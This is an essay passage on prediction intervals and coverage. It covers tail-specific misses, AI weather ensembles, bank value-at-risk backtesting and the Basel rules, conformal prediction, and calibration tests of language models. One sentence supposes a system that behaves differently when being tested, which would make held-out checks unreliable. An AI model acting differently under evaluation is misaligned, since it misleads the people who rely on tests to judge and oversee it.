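A miss on one side of an interval often matters more than a miss on the other. Cuonzo and Deliu (2026), in *Conformal Prediction Intervals with Tail-Specific Guarantees*, give the example of a patient with high blood pressure who has just had surgery. The main concern is a sudden rise in pressure, which could cause a stroke, although very low pressure is also dangerous. Similarly, an investor cares more about returns below the interval than above it.

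95% coverage requires only that the miss rates above and below the interval add up to 5%. People often assume that each rate is 2.5%, but all the misses can lie on the harmful side. The unfocused forecaster described earlier had unequal miss rates on any given day, but they balanced over the whole record. Coverage doesn't require that balance either.

Choosing the shortest interval can produce this result deliberately. Suppose insurance claims start at £1,000 and follow a Pareto distribution in which the probability of a claim above x thousand pounds is 1/x². Two 95% intervals are:

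| Interval | Width | Claims below | Claims above |
|---|---|---|---|
| £1,013 to £6,325 | £5,312 | 2.5% | 2.5% |
| £1,000 to £4,472 | £3,472 | 0% | 5% |

Anyone who judges forecasts by coverage and width would prefer the second interval, because it has the same coverage and is 35% narrower. But twice as many claims exceed its upper bound as exceed the first interval's. Those claims average £8,944, twice the bound, according to the formula for the Pareto average.

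*Geometry of tail allocation in conformal prediction intervals* (Wang, 2026) shows that when one tail is much heavier than the other, the shortest interval at a given coverage puts nearly all the misses in the heavy tail. Moving the bound inwards saves the most width in that tail, but the largest misses also occur there.

Counting misses above and below separately would reveal the imbalance. If the two kinds are equally likely and independent, six misses in a row on the same side have a probability of about 3%. Cuonzo and Deliu build each bound separately with conformal prediction, so that each side has its own guaranteed maximum miss rate. A manager could then allow 4% of outcomes below the interval and only 1% above it. But the guarantee needs enough past cases for calibration. According to Wang, a finite bound with a miss rate of 1 in 1,000 on one side requires at least 999.

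Weather forecasters call the repeated runs described earlier an ensemble. *Probabilistic AI models outperform numerical weather prediction models* (Wessel, Spuler and colleagues, 2026) tested ensembles on land temperatures in 2022. Temperatures were above every run of the European Centre for Medium-Range Weather Forecasts' physics-based ensemble far more often than below every run. When a place broke its historical heat record for that month and hour, the temperature was above every physics-based run in 39% to 45% of cases, depending on how far ahead the forecast was made. For WeatherNext 2, an AI model, the figure was 9% to 17%.

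These percentages exaggerate the bias, as grouping cases by outcome generally does. Van Velthoven, Decancq and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond the record*, note that even a perfect forecast of the average temperature will look too low on days that turned out unusually hot. A fairer test compares, across all days, how often records occurred with how often the ensemble predicted them. Wessel and colleagues found that, for three-day forecasts, records occurred 1.48 times as often as the physics-based ensemble predicted and 0.97 times as often as WeatherNext 2 predicted.

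The all-days comparison also showed that a statistically corrected version of the physics-based forecast predicted records too often. Records occurred only 0.72 times as often as it predicted, which partly explains why it missed about as few of them as the AI models did. Wessel and colleagues suspect that the normal distribution used for the correction had tails too heavy for record temperatures, so a normal distribution does not always understate extremes.

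The direction of the errors can also depend on which data the forecasts are checked against. Van Velthoven and colleagues used a coarser grid and, for their main results, a different reconstruction of past weather. They found that the physics-based ensemble predicted the most extreme heat records too often. The AI ensembles still did better than the physics-based one on heat and cold records at nearly every forecast length.

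Choosing between such systems depends on how harmful each kind of error is. *Can We Trust Evaluations of AI Weather Forecasts for Extremes?* (Biegert, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) compared single-value forecasts. The AI models predicted too few records, so most of their errors on records were misses, while the physics-based model's were mostly false alarms. The physics-based model tended to do best when the researchers scored only days when a record occurred, which ignores false alarms. The AI models generally did better on scores that covered all days. One of those scores penalises a false alarm three times as much as a miss when the forecast and outcome are on opposite sides of the record and equally far from it. For a heatwave warning, many health officials would probably want misses penalised more than false alarms.

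### When the hit rate is enough

The hit rate is enough to measure harm when every miss does about the same harm, whatever its size or direction. Suppose a delivery company promises a time window and refunds £5 whenever the parcel arrives outside it. With 95% coverage, refunds cost an average of 25p per parcel, whether the late parcels are ten minutes or ten days late. But if many customers stop using the company after a ten-day delay, it also loses their business, so the total cost does depend on the size of the miss.

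Coverage can also be nearly enough when the outcome has natural limits. The ratings of London homes run from 1 to 100, so no miss can exceed 99 points, and an error thousands of times the usual size can't dominate the average penalty. Hospital arrivals, insurance claims and investment losses have no such limit, or have one so high that it offers little protection.

A contract can fix what one party pays for a miss, but the total cost still depends on the size of the miss. Suppose an agency agrees to supply all the extra nurses for a fixed fee whenever arrivals exceed the upper bound. The hospital then pays the same for 14 extra patients as for 227, while the agency bears the cost of the large misses and would need to know their size to set the fee.

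## What did banks learn from counting misses?

Banks have counted misses for their supervisors since the late 1990s, and their records cover a severe financial crisis. The misses are in a forecast called value at risk, or VaR. A bank with a one-day 99% VaR of €50 million estimates that its trading positions have a 1% chance of losing more than €50 million by the end of the next day. VaR is a one-sided prediction interval that covers every gain and every loss up to that amount. Banks call a miss, a day when the loss exceeds VaR, an exception. A trading year has about 250 days, so a correct 99% VaR should produce two or three exceptions a year.

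A bank's daily trading result usually includes fees and commissions, which VaR does not forecast, and this steady income can offset a loss that would otherwise count as an exception. In *Supervisory framework for the use of "backtesting"* (1996), the Basel Committee, which sets international standards for bank supervision, therefore urged banks to test VaR against hypothetical results as well as actual ones. A hypothetical result is what the bank would have gained or lost if it had kept the previous evening's positions unchanged.

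### Testing the number and the timing

In 1995 the economist Paul Kupiec published a test of whether the number of exceptions fits the stated rate. It compares how probable the record is under two exception rates, the stated rate q and the observed rate q̂. For x exceptions in n days, the test statistic is

$$LR = -2\ln\frac{(1-q)^{n-x}\,q^{x}}{(1-\hat q)^{n-x}\,\hat q^{x}}$$

The observed rate always fits at least as well, so the statistic is never negative. If the model is correct and the record is long, the statistic exceeds 3.84 only 5% of the time.

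Four exceptions in 250 days is a rate of 1.6%. That record is 1.47 times as probable at a true rate of 1.6% as at 1%. Twice the natural logarithm of 1.47 is 0.77, which is below the cut-off of 3.84, so the model passes. Over 250 days, the test accepts one to six exceptions and rejects seven or more. It also rejects zero, which suggests that VaR is too high. A correct model fails in about 9.5% of years, rather than the intended 5%, because the cut-off is only approximate when exceptions are so few.

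Peter Christoffersen's 1998 test uses the same idea to check whether exceptions are independent. One explanation gives every day the same exception rate. The other has separate rates for days that follow an exception and days that follow an ordinary day. Here are two years with four exceptions each:

| | Spread-out year | Clustered year |
|---|---|---|
| Days with exceptions | 30, 95, 160, 220 | 101, 102, 103, 104 |
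| Kupiec statistic | 0.77 | 0.77 |
| Exceptions after an ordinary day | 4 of 245 | 1 of 245 |
| Exceptions after an exception | 0 of 4 | 3 of 4 |
| Christoffersen statistic | 0.13 | 23.5 |

The cut-off is again 3.84, so the clustered year fails by a wide margin. Four exceptions are few for this approximation too, but a direct calculation supports the result. If four exceptions fell at random, the chance that they would land on four consecutive days would be about 1 in 640,000. Clustering matters to the bank because four large losses in one week use up capital that it has no time to replace.

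However, Christoffersen's test compares only neighbouring days. If the exceptions had come on days 101, 103, 105 and 107, the statistic would be 0.13, the same as in the spread-out year. A later test by Christoffersen and Denis Pelletier uses the waiting times between exceptions, because clustering produces many short waits and a few very long ones.

### The traffic-light rule

The Basel Committee chose a simpler test. Supervisors count exceptions to the one-day 99% VaR over the latest 250 trading days and place the bank in one of three zones. Zero to four exceptions is green, five to nine is yellow, and ten or more is red. The binomial probabilities in the Basel Committee's *Guidance on use of the internal models approach* show how often a model would land in each zone if its exceptions were independent:

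| True coverage | Green | Yellow | Red |
|---|---|---|---|
| 99% (correct) | 89.2% | 10.8% | 0.03% |
| 98% | 43.9% | 53.1% | 3.0% |
| 97% | 12.8% | 65.1% | 22.1% |
| 95% | 0.5% | 19.0% | 80.5% |

A correct model almost never reaches the red zone, but a model that misses twice as often as it should stays in the green zone in 44% of years. The Basel Committee acknowledged that no single threshold would pass nearly all correct models and catch nearly all faulty ones, so it added the yellow zone. Supervisors normally penalize a bank in that zone unless it can show that its model is sound.

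A small difference in coverage can also mean a large difference in the bound. For normally distributed results, a 97% bound lies 1.88 standard deviations below the average and a 99% bound lies 2.33 below, nearly 25% further.

Under the 1996 rules, the penalty for too many misses was extra capital. A bank's capital requirement was roughly its VaR times a multiplier. The multiplier was 3 in the green zone, rose from 3.4 to 3.85 across the yellow zone, and reached 4 in the red zone. The increases were meant to bring a faulty VaR bound back to a 99% standard.

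Because the multiplier stops rising at ten exceptions, a bank can gain by understating its risk. Suppose its trading results are normally distributed and its "99%" VaR covers only 95% of days, which makes the VaR 29% too low. The multiplier would average about 3.94, compared with 3.05 for a correct model, but the bank would still need about 9% less capital than with a correct model. The main deterrent is the supervisor's power to reject the model.

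Begley, Purnanandam and Zheng (2014), in *Strategic under reporting of bank risk*, found evidence that banks respond to such incentives. Banks had substantially more exceptions in the quarter after their equity capital fell, especially when the financial system was under stress. Turbulent markets could have caused both, so to help separate that explanation from deliberate under-reporting, the researchers used a point in the Basel rules where the benefit of under-reporting changes abruptly. The result supported deliberate under-reporting. A forecaster that is penalized for every increase in its stated bound may therefore understate its uncertainty.

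### Exceptions in 2007 and 2008

Annual-report extracts from Deutsche Bank (2019) list 12 exceptions in 2007, 35 in 2008 and one in 2009. The bank would have expected two or three a year, and chance cannot plausibly explain 35. The bank attributed most of them to extreme market events and said that VaR remained appropriate "under normal market conditions". That is a serious limitation, because a bank most needs its capital in abnormal conditions. Deutsche Bank also ran stress tests, which estimate losses in severe scenarios. It had updated the scenarios using events from 2007 and early 2008, but several still underestimated the market moves of late 2008.

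In its report for 2007, UBS disclosed "many backtesting exceptions" and a net loss of 4.4 billion Swiss francs, almost all of it from positions tied to American housing. Its VaR model applied the market movements of the previous five years to its current positions, so it could only anticipate losses like those of that period. The market for mortgage-related products had been large and easy to trade in until 2007. Much of the exposure was in highly rated securities, which UBS had not identified as a dangerous concentration. According to *UBS report lists failures in risk management*, the bank's own inquiry later called its investment bank's dependence on VaR "inappropriate".

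The problem was widespread. Campbell, in *The risk of value-at-risk*, reported that exceptions soared at major banks in 2008. The clearest evidence on their timing comes from two Federal Reserve economists, O'Brien and Szerszen (2014), in *An Evaluation of Bank VaR Measures for Market Risk*, who had confidential daily data from five large American banks:

| Bank | Exceptions before June 2007 | Exceptions from June 2007 | Largest overshoot ÷ average VaR, from June 2007 |
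|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.3% of days | 4.0% of days | 1.1 |
| 2 | 0.0% | 10.0% | 38 |
| 3 | 0.1% | 3.4% | 2.2 |
| 4 | 0.1% | 5.1% | 26 |
| 5 | 0.0% | 2.7% | 2.7 |

Over the whole period, four of the five banks had exception rates that did not differ significantly from 1%, so they would have passed a test that only counted exceptions. But all five failed the test for independence, because almost all the exceptions came during the crisis. The banks' VaR had been too high for years and then became much too low, and the two errors roughly cancelled out. Averaging could hide a hospital's bad flu-season forecasts in the same way, although the crisis, unlike flu season, came at a time nobody knew in advance.

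The exceptions also varied widely in size. Bank 2's worst loss exceeded its VaR by 38 times the bank's average VaR during the crisis.

Within the crisis period, O'Brien and Szerszen could reject independence of exceptions at only three of the five banks. Bank 2 was not among the three, although it had the highest exception rate. Its exceptions were frequent throughout the crisis, with no significant further clustering. A very bad model can therefore pass a clustering test if the record begins after conditions have changed, so the test needs to be used alongside the count of exceptions.

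Slow updating explains much of the failure. The banks estimated VaR from one to five years of past market data, so each turbulent day at first made up only a small part of the record. O'Brien and Szerszen compared the banks' figures with a GARCH model, which updates its estimate of the variance every day:

$$\sigma_t^2 = b_0 + b_1\sigma_{t-1}^2 + b_2\varepsilon_{t-1}^2$$

Here σ² is the estimated variance and ε is the previous day's surprise, the difference between the actual and expected result. A large surprise raises the next day's variance estimate, and therefore its VaR. The effect then fades at a rate set mainly by b₁.

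With normally distributed surprises, this model had exceptions on 2.4% to 3.4% of crisis days, more than twice as often as it should have. Christoffersen's test found significant clustering at only one bank, so faster updating removed most of the clustering. The model achieved this using only each bank's past trading results, with no information about current positions. It also overreacted to single large losses.

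The banks became cautious again after the crisis. *An evaluation of bank measures for market risk* (O'Brien and Szerszeń, 2017) extended the comparison to that period and found that VaR was once more too high.

### Why regulators moved to expected shortfall

Like any quantile, VaR does not depend on the size of the losses beyond it. Suppose a trading position loses £100 million on 0.5% of days and nothing on the others. Its 99% VaR is zero, because the chance of any loss is below 1%. If the possible loss were £1 billion, VaR would still be zero. A trader with a VaR limit could hold any amount of this position without reaching that limit.

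VaR can also penalise spreading risk. Three independent positions of this kind have a 1.5% chance of at least one loss on a given day. Each has a VaR of zero, but together they have a VaR of £100 million.

Expected shortfall at the 97.5% level is the average loss over the worst 2.5% of outcomes. For the single position, a fifth of those outcomes are losses of £100 million, so its expected shortfall is £20 million. If the possible loss were £1 billion, the expected shortfall would be £200 million. For the three positions together it is £60 million, the sum of their separate figures. The expected shortfall of combined positions can never exceed that sum.

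In 2012 the Basel Committee proposed replacing VaR with expected shortfall for setting capital, because VaR fails to capture losses in the tail. It later settled on the 97.5% level, which gives nearly the same figure as a 99% VaR when losses are normal:

| Distribution of losses | 99% VaR | 97.5% expected shortfall |
|---|---|---|
| Normal | 2.33 standard deviations | 2.34 standard deviations |
| Student t, 4 degrees of freedom | 2.65 standard deviations | 2.82 standard deviations |

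The change raises the figure by only about 7% for the t distribution. It matters more for positions like the £100 million example, where rare losses are far larger than any loss within the VaR bound.

### Can anyone check expected shortfall?

Expected shortfall is harder to check than VaR because it depends on the size of a few extreme losses. A correct model produces only about six losses a year beyond its 97.5% VaR, and one very large loss can dominate their average. O'Brien and Szerszen estimated expected shortfall with a version of their GARCH model designed for extreme losses. On crisis days when losses exceeded that model's VaR, they averaged 20% to 83% more than the expected shortfall it had forecast, depending on the bank.

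There is also a theoretical objection. A good score for forecasts should give its best average result to a forecaster who reports the true value. Squared error does this for an average, and other scores do it for a quantile such as VaR. In 2011 the statistician Tilmann Gneiting showed that no score does it for expected shortfall alone. Two positions show why:

1. The steady position loses £20 million every day, so its expected shortfall is £20 million.
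2. The risky position is the one from before, which loses £100 million on 0.5% of days. Its expected shortfall is also £20 million.
3. If a suitable score existed, a forecast of £20 million would have the best average score for each position. It would then also have the best average score when a coin toss decides each day which position the bank holds.
4. But the expected shortfall with the coin toss is £28 million. The worst 2.5% of outcomes consist of 0.25% at £100 million and 2.25% at £20 million.

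The score would therefore fail to favour the true value in the coin-toss case, so no such score can exist.

Tobias Fissler and Johanna Ziegel proved in 2016 that a score can work if the forecaster reports VaR and expected shortfall together. The two positions then call for different forecasts, because the steady one has a VaR of £20 million and the risky one has a VaR of zero. For a VaR forecast v, a positive expected-shortfall forecast e and an actual loss y, one such score is

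$$S = \ln e + \frac{1}{e}\left[v + \frac{\max(y-v,\,0)}{0.025}\right]$$

A lower score is better. On average, the part in square brackets is smallest when v is the true 97.5% VaR, and its smallest value is the true expected shortfall, ES. Substituting that value leaves ln e + ES/e, which is smallest when e equals ES. A bank can use the score to compare two models, but the score has no natural pass mark, so a supervisor cannot tell from one model's score whether the bank's capital is adequate.

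Carlo Acerbi and Balázs Székely argued in 2014 that supervisors do not need such a score. A score is useful for choosing between models, they reasoned, but a supervisor wants to know whether one model is acceptable. One of their tests adds up the losses beyond VaR, each divided by that day's forecast of expected shortfall:

$$Z = 1 - \frac{1}{0.025\,n}\sum_{\text{exceptions}}\frac{\text{loss}}{\text{forecast expected shortfall}}$$

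For a correct model, Z averages zero. A negative value means that large losses were more frequent or more severe than the forecasts implied. For a year of typical data, a value below about −0.7 is significant at the 5% level. With 250 days and six exceptions, each exactly as large as the forecast expected shortfall, Z is 0.04. If one of the six losses were ten times the forecast, Z would be −1.4 and the model would fail with the same number of exceptions. The test accounts for the size of misses, but one day can decide the result.

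### The current rules

Under the Basel Committee's standards, banks that use their own models now calculate capital from expected shortfall, but the test of those models has changed much less. *Internal models approach*, in the version effective from January 2023, still has supervisors count exceptions to a one-day 99% VaR over 250 days. The zones have the same boundaries, though the yellow zone is now called amber, and the multiplier still rises by a third from green to red. Banks must count exceptions in both actual and hypothetical results and use the higher number. A day with a missing result or missing VaR also counts as an exception.

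Each trading desk has its own limits of 12 exceptions a year at 99% and 30 at 97.5%. A desk that exceeds either limit must use a standard formula for its capital instead of its own model. These limits are generous, since a desk whose 99% VaR really covers only 95% of days would have about a 52% chance of staying within the limit of 12.

The size of an exception does not affect the zone or a desk's limits. In 1996 the Basel Committee said that losses far beyond VaR should concern supervisors more than losses just beyond it, and it let them consider the size of losses when deciding on a penalty in the yellow zone. A bank's capital now depends on its estimate of the average loss in the tail, while the required count measures only how often losses pass a bound.

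## Can a system reach 95% coverage without knowing where it is unsure?

A forecaster can reach exactly 95% coverage without using any data. Suppose that each morning it randomly gives the hospital either an unlimited interval for the number of patients, with probability 95%, or an empty one, with probability 5%. Only the unlimited intervals contain the actual number, and they always do. The choice doesn't need to be random. *Online Conformal Prediction via Universal Portfolio Algorithms* (2026) describes a "Trivial Predictor" that repeats a fixed cycle, which for 95% coverage would be 19 unlimited intervals and one empty one. Its coverage is exactly 95% at the end of every cycle.

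Anyone who looked at these intervals would reject them at once, but the coverage figure gives no warning. Liang, Ren and Chen (2026), in *Optimal training-conditional regret for online conformal prediction*, use a measure that does. Like the classifier test described earlier, it averages the size of the gap between the probability of a hit and the nominal level, in this case over days. The gap is 5 points for an unlimited interval and 95 points for an empty one, so the average is

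$$0.95 \times 5 + 0.05 \times 95 = 9.5 \text{ points}$$

The average coverage is perfect because the positive and negative gaps cancel. But a tester can calculate this measure directly only when they know the true probabilities, as in a simulation.

Event probabilities have the same weakness. In *Calibeating*, Foster and Hart (2023) imagine a place where it rains every other day. One forecaster says 100% before each wet day and 0% before each dry one, while another says 50% every day. Both are calibrated, but only the first distinguishes wet days from dry ones.

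### Calibration against any weather

The second forecaster had to know how often it rains. Foster and Vohra (1998) proved in *Asymptotic Calibration* that a forecaster can be calibrated in the long run without knowing even that. They treat forecasting as a game against an opponent who may choose the weather to make the forecasts look bad.

If the forecaster follows a fixed rule, an adversary who controls the weather can work out each forecast in advance, make it rain whenever the forecast chance of rain is below 50%, and keep the day dry otherwise. Each forecast is then wrong by at least 50 percentage points. For example, every day with a 30% forecast is wet and every day with a 70% forecast is dry.

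A forecaster can avoid this problem by randomising, because the weather must be chosen before the random draw. For example, the forecaster might toss a coin to choose between 45% and 55%. The weather then can't be chosen according to which side of 50% the forecast falls on, and if it rains more often, the forecaster can raise both numbers. Foster and Vohra showed that some strategy of randomised forecasts brings the stated and observed frequencies as close together as the forecaster likes, however the weather is chosen.

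Hart (2022), in *Calibrated Forecasts*, gives a short proof:

1. Suppose the forecaster knew Nature's strategy, including the odds of any dice Nature rolls. The forecaster could announce each day's true probability of rain, rounded to the nearest 10%.
2. A forecast of 70% would then mean a true probability between 65% and 75%. Over enough of these days, luck would typically move the observed frequency by at most another 5 points, so the error would be at most 10 points.
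3. The forecaster therefore has a good reply to each strategy that Nature could choose. By von Neumann's minimax theorem, in a game with finitely many moves, some single randomised strategy must then be good against all of them.

The third step is surprising, because having a solution for each case doesn't usually mean that one solution works for all of them. Hart recounts that several journals rejected the paper, saying the result "cannot be true". He also shows that N³ days are enough to reduce the expected calibration error to 1/N, so 1,000 days are enough for an error of 10 percentage points and a million days for an error of 1 percentage point.

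Good calibration alone therefore doesn't show that a forecaster understands the weather. Foster and Hart recommend testing expertise with the Brier score, the average squared difference between the stated probability and the outcome (1 for rain, 0 for no rain). In the place where it rains every other day, the first forecaster scores a perfect 0 and the second scores 0.25.

This route to calibration needs a long record of forecasts, with feedback after each one. A language model that answers 1,000 test questions without learning any of the outcomes can't use it. The result matters more for systems that keep adjusting their forecasts as outcomes arrive.

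### Split conformal prediction on twenty days

Intervals make it easier to reach a target without understanding the problem, because the forecaster chooses the range. Split conformal prediction uses past errors to reach the target. The version below widens intervals a model has already given, as Epstein and colleagues did in FermiEval.

Suppose a second model makes the same central forecasts for the hospital as the first, but its 95% intervals extend only 10 patients either way. On the twenty days recorded at the start, they would have contained 12 of the outcomes, or 60%. The correction has five steps:

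1. Set aside a calibration set of cases that played no part in fitting the model. Here it is the twenty days.
2. Give each case an error score, which is how far the outcome lies outside its interval. For bounds l and u and outcome y, the score is the larger of l − y and y − u, so it is negative when the outcome is safely inside. On day 13, the interval was 139–159 and 187 patients arrived, so the score is 28. On day 1, the interval was 124–144 and 131 arrived, so the score is −7.
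3. Sort the scores. The twenty days give −8, −7, −7, −6, −5, −4, −4, −3, −2, −1, −1, 0, 3, 3, 5, 5, 7, 9, 12 and 28.
4. For n cases and nominal level 1 − α, multiply 1 − α by n + 1 and round up. The result is the rank of the score to use. For 95%, 0.95 × 21 is 19.95, so the method uses the 20th score, 28.
5. Extend both ends of every new interval by that score.

The same scores give intervals at other levels:

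| Nominal level | Rank of the score | Added to each side | New interval | Average coverage, at least |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 80% | 17th | 7 | forecast ± 17 | 81.0% |
| 90% | 19th | 12 | forecast ± 22 | 90.5% |
| 95% | 20th | 28 | forecast ± 38 | 95.2% |
| 99% | 21st | no limit | unlimited | 100% |

With only 20 calibration cases, a 99% interval would have to be set by the 21st-smallest score, which doesn't exist, so the only interval guaranteed to reach 99% coverage is an unlimited one. A finite interval with that guarantee needs at least 99 calibration cases.

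The guarantee is for marginal coverage and requires exchangeability, meaning that the order of the calibration cases and the new case carries no information. The new day's score is then equally likely to take any of the 21 places in the ranking. The new 95% interval misses only if that score exceeds all twenty old scores, which has a probability of at most 1/21, or 4.8%.

That probability averages over all the calibration sets the hospital might have collected. With only twenty days in each set, about one set in eight would leave true coverage below 90%. One extreme day can also make the 95% intervals much wider. If a train crash had brought 400 patients on day 13, every later 95% interval would extend 251 patients either way, while the 90% intervals would not change.

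*Theoretical Foundations of Conformal Prediction* (Angelopoulos, Barber and Bates, 2024) explains that the guarantee holds even for a model that fits the data extremely badly. A model that forecast 100 patients every day would get a 95% interval of 13 to 187 with the same guarantee, and its lack of information would show only in the interval's width.

### What conformal prediction repaired in FermiEval

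Epstein and colleagues applied this correction to the language models' intervals, using 500 questions for calibration and another 500 for testing. At the 99% level, the method takes the 496th of the 500 scores. Coverage rose from about 65% to about 99%. Averaged over three models, the interval score at this level fell from 293 to 119, a drop of 59%, although the paper's abstract gives 54%.

The corrected intervals were still not very informative. GPT-4o-mini's 99% intervals had an average score of 109 after correction. The questions ask for powers of ten, and each score is the interval's width plus 200 for every power of ten by which the answer falls outside it. With 99% coverage, the intervals miss only about five of the 500 answers, so the average score is roughly the average width plus twice the average distance of a miss. An average of 109 means that either the average interval spanned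 at least 36 powers of ten or the misses were off by at least 36 powers of ten on average. For the number of pennies needed to cover Pennsylvania, an interval of that width would run from about 10⁻⁵ to 10³¹.

The correction also did not change the model's own uncertainty estimates, so anyone who asked the same model without the correction would get the same narrow ranges as before. The researchers set the extra width using 500 answers that they had and the model did not. At a given confidence level, the correction widened every range by the same number of powers of ten on each side, so it gave no new information about which questions were hard.

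Polson and Zantedeschi (2026) prove in *Bayes with No Shame* that when a system is built from several parts, such as a language model with a conformal layer around it, a guarantee for one part need not carry over to another. A coverage guarantee, for example, need not mean that the underlying predictions are good. A developer can truthfully report 99% coverage for the whole system, but that figure describes the model and the calibration data together.

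### When new cases differ from the old ones

In use, a system often meets cases unlike those in its calibration set, and the guarantee then lapses. Cham, Tama and Wang (2026), in *Know When the Equation Is Wrong*, measured the effect on scientific equations. A language model proposed formulas for data on subjects such as chemical reactions and population growth. The researchers fitted the formulas and used split conformal prediction to build 90% intervals. They then tested the intervals on new inputs within the range of the training data and on inputs beyond it. The results cover 109 problems:

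| Source of the equations | Within the range | Beyond it, fixed width | Beyond it, width based on disagreement |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini, one equation | 89.4% | 64.6% | – |
| LLM-SR, an earlier search method | 88.3% | 63.5% | 92.8% |
| Cham and colleagues' search, with feedback | 90.1% | 62.7% | 96.4% |
| Ensemble-SINDy, no language model | 89.9% | 36.5% | 76.2% |

The first two columns use ordinary conformal intervals, with one width for each problem. A tester who saw only the first column would have no reason to expect the results in the second.

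Coverage fell very unevenly across the 109 problems. With the researchers' own search and fixed widths, coverage beyond the range was still at least 88% on 58 of them. The other 51 must have averaged 34% or less, since the overall average was 62.7%.

Giving the language model feedback on how well its formulas fitted cut the median squared error beyond the range by a factor of 40, but coverage there was slightly lower, at 62.7% compared with 67.1% without feedback. A likely reason is that the better equations also had smaller errors on the calibration data, which made the intervals narrower.

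Using disagreement between equations worked much better. The researchers kept up to 24 equations for each problem and widened the interval wherever the equations' predictions diverged. This gives the system some information about where it is unsure, and it needed no outcomes from beyond the range. The method still has no guarantee there, because all the predictions can agree and be wrong, which may partly explain why Ensemble-SINDy reached only 76%.

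Conditions can also change while the questions stay the same. Suppose a neighbouring hospital closes and, on average, 25 more patients arrive each day than the model predicts. If the errors were normal with the earlier standard deviation of 11.5, intervals of ±22.5 patients would cover only 41% of days, and nearly all the misses would be above the upper bound.

A third kind of difference comes from how people use the system. Suppose the narrowest fifth of its intervals cover 85% of outcomes and the rest cover 97.5%, which gives 95% coverage overall. If a company acts only on the narrowest intervals because they look most certain, its miss rate is 15%, three times the stated 5%. The remedy is to set the rule for choosing cases first, then calibrate on past cases the rule would have chosen, as with any group defined in advance.

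If a system behaves differently when someone is testing it, any held-out check would be unreliable, because the hits would come from behaviour that users never see.

### Adjusting the intervals after a miss

When outcomes arrive one at a time, a forecaster can respond to misses as they happen. Gibbs and Candès introduced a method for this in *Adaptive Conformal Inference Under Distribution Shift* (2021). Their version adjusts the nominal level, but a later one adjusts the width directly and is easier to follow. If the interval extends m patients either side of the forecast, the rule for 95% coverage is

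$$m_{\text{next}} = m + \eta \times (\text{miss} - 0.05)$$

Here "miss" is 1 after a miss and 0 after a hit, and η sets the step size. With η = 10, a miss adds 9.5 patients to each side and a hit removes 0.5. Undoing one miss takes 19 hits, so the width stays steady only if about one day in twenty is a miss.

The long-run guarantee follows from this, because the width can't drift far. Suppose no forecast error can exceed 100 patients. If the interval extends further than that from the forecast, it must contain the outcome, so it will shrink. If m falls below zero, the interval is empty and must miss, so it will grow. Under the bound that Angelopoulos and colleagues prove, the miss rate over T days in this example differs from 5% by at most 11/T, which is 1.1 percentage points over 1,000 days. The bound holds for any sequence of outcomes, even one chosen by an opponent.

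But the misses have to happen before the intervals can adapt. After the neighbouring hospital closes, 95% coverage requires intervals of about 44 patients either way, up from 22.5. Each miss beyond the usual rate of one in twenty adds 10 patients to each side, so the adjustment takes about two extra misses. With η = 1, it would take about 21. As with the banks, average coverage over the whole record can be right even though the misses cluster just after conditions change. The rule also adds the same width whether a miss is two patients beyond the bound or 200.

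Large steps also have a drawback. With a fixed step size, the interval width never settles, even if conditions stay the same. Angelopoulos and colleagues warn that this can produce many unlimited and empty intervals, like those of the degenerate forecaster. Shrinking the steps over time avoids these swings but makes the intervals adapt more slowly to later changes.

*The cost of enforcing long-run coverage* (Gui, Barber and Ma, 2026) shows that some of this instability is unavoidable if the long-run target is too strict. Even an ideal forecaster, with exactly a 95% chance of a hit every day, has lucky and unlucky runs. Over 10,000 days, its number of misses has a standard deviation of about 22, but the rule above keeps the total within 11 of the expected 500. To stay closer to 500 than the ideal forecaster would, a method has to give intervals that are too narrow after a lucky run and too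 wide after an unlucky one.

Gui and colleagues found where this trade-off begins. If the permitted deviation in the number of misses grows at least as fast as the square root of the number of days, a method can stay within that limit on any sequence. When the cases are alike, the same method's daily coverage errors also add up no faster than those of split conformal prediction, apart from a constant factor. With a stricter limit, no method can do both.

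Liang and colleagues propose a different method for independent cases whose distribution may change. While conditions look stable, it updates its error threshold only occasionally, waiting longer each time. If the recent hit rate differs from the nominal level by more than chance would explain, it recalibrates from scratch. It checks many recent periods of different lengths, because a spell with too many hits can cancel out a spell with too few. This avoids constant small adjustments, but the method can't respond to a change until there is evidence of it.

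### Confidence figures that contradict each other

A system's confidence can match the observed frequencies and still break the rules of probability. Matta, Naphade and Zou (2026), in *Rethinking Uncertainty Evaluation in Large Language Models*, argue that calibration tests do not detect this. Suppose a model answers 60% of questions correctly and gives 60% confidence to any answer it is asked about. It is calibrated on the answers it chooses. But it also gives 60% to each of two conflicting answers to the same question, and their probabilities cannot add up to 120%.

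Matta and colleagues used a set of tests they call CoherenceBench to look for such contradictions, mainly in Qwen-30B-A3B-Thinking, an open-weight reasoning model. They sampled 16 answers to each factual question and asked the model how confident it was in each one. Its confidence in the different answers to a question should have added up to 1, but the total was off by about 5 on average. The model was nearly certain of almost everything it said, including answers that contradicted each other.

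Another test used two-step questions, such as "In which country was the founder of this company born?" Supplying the founder's name makes the question easier, so the model's confidence should not fall. Here the researchers measured confidence as the share of the 16 sampled answers that agreed. On 31% of the questions, the model was more confident about the full question than about the second step alone.

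Some of that 31% is probably noise. If the true share of agreeing answers were 80% for both versions, the harder version would still come out ahead about 41% of the time with samples of 16. The confidence figures were also poorly calibrated, with a typical error of 25 percentage points for the sampling measure and 78 for stated confidence. So the experiment found contradictions in a badly calibrated model, and the claim that a calibrated model can contradict itself depends on the argument about constant confidence, which is sound.

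The paper's abstract also says that common ways of improving calibration leave these contradictions unchanged, but the paper's results are more mixed. When a small Llama model was told to think step by step, its calibration error fell by 22%. The average gap between its confidence in two-step questions and the product of its confidence in the separate steps also fell, by 41%. Of two larger models, the one with extra training on human feedback had a lower calibration error but a 15% larger gap.

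A model's intervals can also contradict each other. If its 95% interval for tomorrow's arrivals is 120–160 and its 90% interval is 110–170, it is assigning less probability to the wider range than to a narrower range inside it. Over many days, the 90% intervals could still cover 90% of outcomes and the 95% intervals 95%, because coverage is counted separately at each level.

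## Which tests look beyond the edge of the interval?

The easiest extra test is to count hits at several levels. A system that can give a 95% interval can usually give 50% and 99% intervals too, and each level has its own target. In the earlier Student t example, where the errors had heavier tails than the system assumed, coverage was right at 95% but not at other levels:

| Nominal level | Actual coverage | Actual ÷ stated misses |
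|---|---|---|
| 50% | 60.6% | 0.8 |
| 80% | 85.6% | 0.7 |
| 90% | 91.9% | 0.8 |
| 95% | 95.0% | 1.0 |
| 99% | 97.8% | 2.2 |
| 99.9% | 99.0% | 9.6 |

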